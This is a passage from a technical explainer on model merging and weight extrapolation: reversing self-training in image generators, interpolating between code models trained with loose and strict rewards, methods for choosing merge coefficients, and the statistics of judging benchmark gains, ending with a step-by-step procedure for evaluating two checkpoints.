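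| Model | Type | Images | FID before | FID after | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-VP | Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.75% |
| EDM-VP | Diffusion | Faces (FFHQ) | 2.39 | 1.12 | 0.85% |
| Flow matching | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | 3.50 | 2.32 | 3.2% |
| xAR-B | Autoregressive | ImageNet | 1.72 | 1.31 | 0.41% |
| xAR-L | Autoregressive | ImageNet | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.36% |
| VAR-d16 | Autoregressive | ImageNet | 3.30 | 2.01 | 0.64% |
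| IMM, 8 steps | Few-step | ImageNet | 1.98 | 1.46 | under 0.005% |
| IMM, 1 step | Few-step | ImageNet | 7.77 | 6.67 | under 0.005% |

Every model improved, and xAR-L's FID of 1.02 was a record for ImageNet at that image size. The improved IMM model produced better images in four steps (1.69) than the original did in eight. The extra training is given as a share of the compute used to train the original model. It includes only the fine-tuning, not the generation of up to 750,000 images or the search for w, which Alemohammad and colleagues chose by its effect on FID. xAR-L still reached 1.05 with only 1,000 generated images, but VAR-d16 needed at least 90,000.

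FID can improve without each image looking more realistic. Alemohammad and colleagues also measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, roughly the share of the real images' variety that the generator covers. For the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, precision fell steadily as w increased, while recall rose and then fell, peaking near the best FID. The improvement therefore came from more variety, and the typical image got somewhat worse.

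Most image generators have a guidance setting, which makes the opposite tradeoff. For VAR-d16, Alemohammad and colleagues got the 2.01 by tuning α and guidance together, with α near 2 and much stronger guidance than usual. Tuning them separately gave 3.01.

### Why the two training directions might oppose each other

Write r_d for the gradient of the loss on real data at the original model, and r_s for the gradient of the loss on the model's own images. A short fine-tuning run moves the weights by about −η·r_s, where η is the total step size, so Neon moves them by +w·η·r_s. The change in the loss on real data is then approximately

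w·η·s + ½·(w·η)²·z

where s is the dot product of r_d and r_s, and z is the curvature of the real-data loss along r_s. (The full version also allows for the optimiser's rescaling of gradients.) If s is negative, the first term lowers the loss, and the best strength is w = −s/(η·z). The best strength should therefore shrink as fine-tuning goes on, which is what Alemohammad and colleagues observed.

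Whether s is negative depends on how the model draws its images. The usual procedures favour images to which the model gives high probability. For example, a language model or autoregressive image generator often runs at a temperature below 1, which makes likely choices even more likely. Training on such images pushes the model further toward the images it already makes likely. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that s is negative if this push is in the direction of the model's existing error and the error is small compared with the push. They argue that both conditions hold for a good model with a sampler that favours likely images.

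In the bowl picture from earlier, suppose the original model's error is (0.3, 0) and training on its own images adds (0.2, 0.1). The worsened copy then has an error of (0.5, 0.1), and the formula gives α* = 2.2. The loss at that point is 0.009, compared with 0.045 for the original. If fine-tuning instead damaged the model in an unrelated direction, say by adding (0, 0.5), α* would be exactly 1 and extrapolation would not reduce the loss.

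When Alemohammad and colleagues fine-tuned on corrupted real photographs instead of generated images, extrapolation brought no improvement. Images from other generators helped, but less than the model's own, apparently because different generators make some of the same mistakes. Extrapolation lowered a diffusion model's FID from 1.97 to 1.38 with its own images, to 1.59 with images from a flow matching model and to 1.80 with images from a few-step model.

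The requirement for a small existing error was not strict in practice. A diffusion model trained on 30,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images reached an FID of 1.87 with Neon, about the same as the 1.85 of a model trained on all of them.

### When reversing makes the model worse

The argument fails if the sampler favours unlikely images, as it would at a temperature above 1. According to Alemohammad and colleagues, ordinary self-training would then improve a good model and Neon would harm it, but such samplers are rare.

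*When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) raises a more serious objection. Using a sampler that favours likely images shows how the generated images differ from the model, but not how the model differs from the real data. If the model is already too varied, training on its own images moves it toward the data and reversing moves it away. For one standard kind of training and sampling, the paper proves that self-training always lowers the model's entropy (how spread out its outputs are) and reversing always raises it. Whether reversing helps therefore depends on whether the model was too varied or not varied enough to begin with.

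Suppose a generator learns a single number, the variance of brightness across images, whose true value is 1. Its sampler produces images with only 80% of the model's variance, and briefly fine-tuning the model on them shrinks its variance by a tenth. The table shows two such models, with the change from fine-tuning reversed using α = 2.

| | Model variance | After self-training | After reversing | Image variance, before reversing | Image variance, after reversing |
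|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Too broad | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Reversing self-training almost fixes the narrow model. It makes the broad model worse, but the variance of that model's images gets closer to the true variance because the extra breadth cancels the sampler's narrowing. *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* therefore distinguishes correcting the model from compensating for the sampler. Neon's results don't show which of the two happened, because FID evaluates only the images. This may not matter to someone who only wants better images, but a model that compensates for one sampler could do worse with another.

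### Loose and strict tests for programs

In May 2026, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues at Meta applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. In competitive programming, a program must give the right answers within time and memory limits. If the reward comes only from small tests, a slow brute-force program passes, and the model learns to write slow programs. The researchers trained separate copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same task with the same training settings, varying only the strictness of the reward. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs under 100 characters, and the strictest used all tests.

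They ran this with a 32-billion-weight model in three settings (reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and working in a terminal) and with a 7-billion-weight model in the first setting. They then evaluated the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, always using the full tests.

Stricter training changed how the model failed on hard problems, but the model didn't solve noticeably more of them. Over three training runs of the 32B model without tools, time and memory failures on hard problems fell from 17.3% when the reward covered inputs up to 1,000 characters to 8.7% when it covered all tests, while wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5% to 49.0%. In one comparison, 43.7% of the programs that failed on time or memory under the loosest reward became wrong answers under the strictest. A model trained to find fast algorithms often gets them wrong on problems at the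 edge of its ability.

A slow program may also be wrong, which would blur these categories. To check, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues reran the slow programs with 100 times the time limit and used another language model to judge those that still didn't finish. Depending on the setting, 5% to 32% of the slow programs also had errors, but the trade-off remained.

With the loose model at α = 0 and the strict one at α = 1, interpolating between them reproduced the range of behaviour that had otherwise required six training runs. The trend continued past both ends. For α above 1, time and memory failures were less frequent than in any trained model, and wrong answers were more frequent. For the 32B model with the Python tool, the share of hard problems solved stayed almost flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Further out it dropped because the models produced malformed output, mostly by running out of tokens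 before finishing. The range without this drop was narrower for the 7B model.

The two models differ by a similar amount in almost every layer, but the difference in behaviour comes mainly from the middle layers. When Zheng, Chambon and colleagues exchanged the middle 32 of the 64 layers between the models, the whole shift in behaviour transferred too. The first 16 and last 16 layers had little effect.

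### Faster programs and pooled attempts

Extrapolation also made correct programs faster. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict model and the extrapolated model at α = 2 solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast. A language model that compared the programs attributed 48% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures and 33% to faster input and output or similar details. But α = 2 is outside the range in which the solve rate stayed flat, so the gain in speed may have come with a lower solve rate.

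The flat solve rate also hides changes in which problems get solved. Along the whole line, 24% of the hard problems were solved at every α, 29% at none and 47% at only some. Part of this variation is luck, since each model had only ten attempts per problem. But luck can't explain why the overlap between two models' solved problems fell steadily with the distance between them, from over 80% for neighbours to about 55% for the two models at the ends of the line.

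One can use this variety by dividing a fixed number of attempts among several models on the line. With 250 attempts per hard problem, the best pool of five models, some of them extrapolated, solved 3.3% more than the best single model. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues chose that pool on the same problems they scored it on, so the figure is an upper limit. On a newer set of problems, a pool chosen on the old set helped only when it was allowed many attempts and many submissions.

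### Siblings that differ in one thing

Most attempts to extrapolate between siblings have failed. ExPO brought no gain when applied to two SFT models with the same base or to two separate RLHF runs. In the code study, extrapolation also left the solve rate level, although it produced faster programs than either trained model did.

Extrapolation could change the behaviour because the two models differed in only one controlled factor. When sibling models differ in data, learning rate and reward, the difference between their weights mixes many changes, most of them irrelevant to any one behaviour. Even a single controlled difference isn't always enough. In a second experiment, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues used one model trained to succeed on the first attempt and another trained to succeed at least once in many attempts. Interpolation moved smoothly between the two, but extrapolation gave only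 modest gains.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern for writing style in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*. They fine-tuned pairs of models from Llama-2-7B toward opposite styles, such as polite and impolite or simple and complex. For many of the five styles they tried, the style kept strengthening as they extrapolated past either model, to about α = −1 and α = 2. Beyond that, perplexity rose sharply and the style became unpredictable. They used only interpolation for the rest of their work.

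In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) wanted to simulate dangerous but believable traffic for testing self-driving cars. They fine-tuned two copies of a model that predicts how vehicles move, rewarding one mainly for causing collisions with the test car and the other mainly for realistic driving. Extrapolating past either copy along the line through both quickly produced unstable models with much lower rewards. But adding more of one copy's task vector was stable and pushed the behaviour further.

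As with any two siblings, extrapolating directly past the aggressive model subtracts part of the realistic model's task vector, which does direct harm because realism was part of the goal. Adding more of the aggressive task vector subtracts nothing. It also strengthens whatever both siblings learned, such as staying on the road, which direct extrapolation leaves unchanged. Nie and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

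Subtracting a model removes whatever it was better at. The loose model in the code study gave fewer wrong answers than the strict one, and extrapolating past the strict model produced more wrong answers. Neon's worsened copies specialised in typical images, and the extrapolated models produced fewer of them. A model trained on toxic comments has few strengths worth keeping, which helps explain why GPT-2 lost so little when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted its toxic task vector.

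## How should the coefficient be chosen, and how far can a reported gain be trusted?

The formulas for the best α depend on quantities that nobody can measure exactly for a real network, so developers choose the coefficient by testing merged models or by estimating how a merged model would behave without building it. As they test more candidates, luck accounts for more of the best score.

### Testing candidates one at a time

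The simplest method is a sweep, which means building the merged model at several values of α, scoring each one on held-out data and keeping the best. Jeong and colleagues found that, for models with 8 and 9 billion weights, building one merged model and scoring it on five benchmarks took six to nine minutes on one H100 graphics card. At that rate, a sweep of 21 values takes two to three hours.

Sweeps become impractical when every model in the merge has its own coefficient. Trying five values for each of eight specialists means testing 390,625 mixtures, which would take the same card several years. MERGE³, a 2025 method by Mencattini and colleagues, reduces the computation per test by estimating a merged model's accuracy from a small part of the benchmark. It uses item response theory, which rates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. According to *Model Merging: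 Foundations and Algorithms* (2026), the method assumes that the merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its sources' abilities. That assumption can fail when the weights interfere, but the search only needs good estimates for merges that improve performance.

### A surface fitted to 36 tests

Jeong and colleagues' own method, SLIM, uses fewer tests instead. It assumes that the score is a quadratic function of the specialists' shares, and it requires the shares to be zero or more and to add up to one. Two kinds of measurement then determine the whole surface: the score M_i of each specialist alone, and the score M_ij of the plain average of each pair. With shares λ, the predicted score is

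score(λ) = Σ λ_i·(2λ_i − 1)·M_i + Σ 4·λ_i·λ_j·M_ij

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Suppose three specialists score 60, 62 and 50, and their pairwise averages score 66, 58 and 59. The predicted score for the average of all three is −(60 + 62 + 50)/9 + 4·(66 + 58 + 59)/9, or about 62.2, so adding the third specialist to the best pair would lower the score. With only two models, the surface is the parabola through three points that gave α* earlier.

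Eight specialists require 8 + 28 = 36 tests, which took 5.2 GPU-hours for Gemma and 3.9 for Llama. Jeong and colleagues checked the surface on 150 new mixtures of all eight specialists. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.94 for Gemma and 0.96 for Llama, and the typical error was one to two points. This accuracy applies only to the average over the five subjects. For Gemma's mathematics scores alone, the rank correlation was −0.24.

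The choice of test points matters when there are few of them. Surfaces fitted to 36 random mixtures had average rank correlations of only 0.47 and 0.33, but a standard correction for overfitting raised them to 0.85 and 0.76. With 60 random mixtures, the fit for Gemma was better than SLIM's.

Because SLIM's shares add up to one, it can't extrapolate past the average of the specialists. On Llama, where the best mixes scaled the task vectors up, an evolutionary search without this limit, using 40 tests, beat SLIM 58.9 to 56.6 on the benchmarks used for selection. On Gemma's held-out benchmarks, SLIM's merge scored 50.3, while a rule that needs no tests scored 50.6. That rule gives each specialist a share proportional to the squared length of its task vector.

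### A separate coefficient for every layer

A single coefficient per model treats all its layers alike. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, start from an existing merge of CLIP specialists and adjust how much of each task vector it contains, separately for 13 groups of layers. With eight tasks, that makes 104 coefficients. Their method, LR-Merge, works like this:

1. Collect 256 unlabelled images for each task and record the label that the task's specialist gives to each one.
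2. Compute how fast the merged model's outputs change as each coefficient changes.
3. Assume that the outputs keep changing at those rates, and find the coefficients that make the merged model agree best with the specialists. This is a convex problem, so a computer solves it quickly without building any more merged models.
4. Move to the new coefficients, then repeat steps 2 and 3 once.

On the eight tasks, LR-Merge raised the accuracy of three kinds of merge by 1.5 to 2.0 points, the best of them from 84.2% to 86.1%. With 20 tasks the gain was about 6 points. Tuning the same coefficients by ordinary gradient descent through the merged network took three times as long to converge on the eight tasks and did no better. In a test with six tasks, a random search given the same time as LR-Merge tried about 580 candidates and finished 5.1 points behind.

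*GRIP* (So, Wu and Lin, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the ratios. It merges the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B with 74 separate ratios, mostly one for each attention module and one for each feed-forward module. The merged model answers mathematics problems and is rewarded for correct answers, with a larger reward if they are short. Training changes only the 74 ratios. Each ratio stays between 0 and 1, so GRIP can interpolate but not extrapolate. Training took 750 steps of 512 answers each, or 384,000 in all.

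The table compares GRIP with the thinking model and with SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. SLERP used a fixed coefficient of α = 0.8, where α = 1 gives the thinking model.

| | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Average | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking model | 73.3% | 89.4% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 56.0% | 76.0% | 10,856 |
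| SLERP, α = 0.8 | 76.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 69.2% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 9,272 |
| GRIP | 80.0% | 86.7% | 94.4% | 70.2% | 51.4% | 76.5% | 7,930 |

GRIP's answers used 27% fewer tokens at about the same accuracy, a reduction large enough to trust. Its half-point gain in average accuracy is too small to trust, because it depends on a 6.7-point lead on AIME 2025, which amounts to two of that test's 30 problems. Without AIME 2025, the thinking model averages 76.7% and GRIP 75.7%.

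### Solving for the coefficients

Sometimes the way the models were trained determines the coefficients. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, want users to be able to set a language model's balance between goals, such as faithfulness and good summarising, at any time. The usual approach trains one model per goal and averages them in the user's preferred proportions. Their method, Bone Soup, instead trains every model on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant in each.

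With two goals and a dominant share of 0.6, model 0 trains on 60% of the first reward and 40% of the second, and model 1 on the reverse. If a user gives the second goal a weight of μ, Bone Soup looks for the α at which the two training mixtures combine to the user's mixture:

(1 − α)·0.4 + α·0.6 = μ, so α = (μ − 0.4)/0.2

Weighting the two goals equally gives α = 0.5. A weight of 0.8 on the second goal gives α = 2, an extrapolation with a coefficient of −1 on model 0. With more goals, the calculation requires inverting the matrix of training mixtures. The developer doesn't have to measure rewards to find the coefficients, but does have to train one model per goal and do some short runs to choose the dominant share.

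Xie and colleagues illustrate Bone Soup with two rewards that depend on two numbers. The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), and the second reward falls faster than the first as the second number moves away from its best value. With equal weights on the rewards, the best point is (2, −0.60). Bone Soup gives (2, −0.58), while averaging the two single-goal optima gives (2, 0). With a weight of 0.8 on the second reward, the best point is (2.6, −0.88). Bone Soup extrapolates to (2.6, −0.97), while mixing the single-goal optima gives (2.6, −0.6). Extrapolation works well in this example, but the rewards are simple quadratics, and a language model could have a barrier or lose its formatting before α = 2.

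### Predicting whether two models will merge well

The weights alone are a poor guide to which models will merge well. Hidekel and Raviv added 40% of one task vector to a model fine-tuned on another task, for 30 combinations of CLIP tasks. The drop in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.12 with the cosine of the angle between the two task vectors, but 0.75 with a forecast that uses unlabelled images and the derivative of the fine-tuned model's outputs. The derivative has to be taken at the fine-tuned model, where the predicted change in outputs had a cosine of 0.95 with the real change. At the pretrained checkpoint, the cosine was 0.12. The forecast is reliable only for small steps. For complete merges, its accuracy predictions were off by 3.5 to 11.8 points.

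Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, combined 28 measurements of each pair of models into one score. They used all 190 pairs of 20 CLIP specialists and tested the score on tasks it had not been fitted to. Its correlation with the merged model's accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the merging method and the size of CLIP, so it accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation. The most useful measurements compared the two models' gradients, which requires a few labelled examples per task. Leaving these out lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while leaving out the angles and distances between task vectors lowered it by only about 0.01.

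In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained 639 small updates to a language model with 3 billion weights, each correcting one factual error. They merged each update with random groups of others and counted how often the correction survived. Survival hardly depended on the size of the update (a correlation of 0.10) or on its largest singular value (0.09). It depended more on how close the model had been to the right answer before training. Updates that survived well did so regardless of which others they were merged with, whereas Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found that success depends on both the partner and the merging method. Updates for single facts probably interfere with each other differently from updates for whole image tasks, so the two results may not conflict.

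Prediction can also help to choose the merging method. *SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to choose between linear averaging, SLERP and TIES for pairs of language models with 7 billion weights. The network's inputs are the weights and the models' behaviour on a few unlabelled prompts. Each pair combined a specialist in one subject with a model from another field. The chosen merges closed 65.0% of the gap between the two in the specialist's subject, compared with 41.8% for the best single method. They still scored 14.5% below the specialist, so the predictor only finds the least harmful merge. For a single pair, building the midpoint and testing it takes minutes and is more reliable than any of these forecasts.

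### Sixty-one right answers against sixty-five

Yang, Fan and colleagues used a method called SURGE to merge two checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run. The merged model scored 54.17% on AIME 2024, and the better checkpoint scored 50.83%. With four answers to each of the 30 problems, the merged model got 65 of 120 answers right and the better checkpoint got 61.

If every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard error of each score (the typical size of its chance error) would be

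√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) = 4.6 points

The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 6.5 points, which is about twice the gain of 3.3 points.

Some problems are much harder than others, so real answers do not behave like coin tosses. Suppose a model always solves ten of the 30 problems, never solves another ten and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. If the model takes the same test again, only the last ten add noise, and the standard error is 2.6 points. For its score on 30 new problems of the same kind, the standard error is 7.9 points, because the new set might be easier or harder. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also distinguishes repeated answers to one task, which measure only sampling noise, from answers to new tasks, which measure wider variation.

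Testing both models on the same problems removes much of this second kind of error. In this example, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of 11.2 points if they answered different sets of 30 problems, but only 3.7 points if they answered the same 30 and the same ones were hard for both. If each model gives one answer per question, the calculation is simpler, because only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share d of n questions, the standard error is about √(d/n). With 1,000 questions and a share of 10%, that is 1 point, compared with 2 points for two models with 70% accuracy tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions.

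Yang, Fan and colleagues report that scores across the four rounds of answers had standard deviations of 6.4 points for SURGE and 8.0 for the better checkpoint. The difference between the two mean scores therefore has a standard error of about 5.1 points. For a gain of 3.3 points to be twice its standard error, they would need about 38 answers per problem instead of four. They don't claim that the gains on individual tests are statistically significant.

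Other measurements of the noise on AIME 2024 agree with this arithmetic. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scored one model 16 times with eight answers per problem, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32 answers per problem and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, roughly the halving expected from four times as many answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that hardware also affects scores, since the same model with the same settings and random seeds scored differently on different computing clusters.

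All of this concerns whether one merged model is better. A claim that a method improves models in general also has to allow for differences between training runs, which are expensive to repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates, from the variation among its own reinforcement learning runs, that establishing a gain of 5 points takes about 16 runs of each method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a 1-point gain would take about 400. Studies of extrapolated reinforcement learning typically have one run per model.

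### The best of many tries

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be one with a lucky error. If ten coefficients are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points, so trying ten coefficients could show a gain of more than 2 points even if none of them improves the model.

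Models at neighbouring coefficients give mostly the same answers, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the bias. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), because the error that all the models share doesn't affect which one scores highest. At r = 0.9 the bias is about half a standard error. In Kiss and colleagues' random-direction control, a coefficient fixed in advance gained nothing, while choosing the best of 25 on the test images produced an apparent gain of 0.03 points. By comparison, the real gain from mixing was only 0.05 points for their narrowest networks.

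The same bias can work against a merged model. Yang, Fan and colleagues compared SURGE with the best of 19 checkpoints on AIME 2024. If all 19 were equally good, the highest score would be about 6.6 points too high on average, given the noise they measured. The checkpoints surely differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller, but SURGE still had to beat a score raised partly by luck. SURGE's own score may also be partly luck, since the neighboring block sizes scored only 51.7% and 50.8%. A fresh test of both models would probably lower both scores, but it is unclear which would fall further.

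### Fair comparisons

Choosing the coefficient on one set of problems and reporting the score on another avoids selection bias. Jeong and colleagues did this with different benchmarks for each subject, which also tests whether the merge's gains extend beyond the benchmarks used for selection. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a comparison of merging methods for a model that makes classification decisions, used only test sets that none of the merged models had trained on. It compared models with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the questions and recalculates the difference between the two models' results on that sample. To check the evaluation itself, it also built the same average twice, and the predictions differed on 0.00% of the decisions.

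A merged model should be compared with the best single model from a search of similar size. If a developer tries ten values of α, for example, the baseline should be the best of about ten checkpoints or training settings, chosen on the same held-out data. Greedy soups meet this standard automatically because they start from the best model in the whole search.

Methods should also be compared at equal computing time. Hidekel and Raviv started each method of tuning the coefficients from the same merge and, in some comparisons, gave each the same amount of time. When they stopped gradient descent on six tasks after as much time as LR-Merge had taken, the two were about equally accurate, so LR-Merge had no clear advantage for a single merge. It saves time when a developer wants several merges of the same specialists, because it can reuse its calculations and find each new set of coefficients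 in seconds. GRIP generated 384,000 answers to train 74 ratios, and the main results don't show how much the thinking model would have gained from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of answers.

### A procedure for two checkpoints

Someone who holds two checkpoints of the same shape can find out in an afternoon whether combining them is worthwhile:

1. Split the available problems into a selection set and a larger confirmation set. Add a few tests of abilities that the models should not lose.
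2. Score both models and their midpoint on the selection set, with the same prompts and settings. If the midpoint is far worse than both, there is a barrier between them, so keep the better model.
3. If the midpoint works, take a small step past the better model, for example to α = 1.2 if that model is at α = 1. Check that the answers still end properly and have not become much longer.
4. If the midpoint is the best of the four, or close to it, also try a point between it and the better model. If the step past the better model is the best, try a slightly longer one. Then choose one candidate and stop searching.
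5. Run the candidate and the better original model on the confirmation set once, with the same problems for both and several answers per problem if the set is small.
6. Calculate the difference problem by problem, along with its standard error. Use the merged model if the gain is at least two standard errors and the other abilities have held up, and otherwise keep the original.
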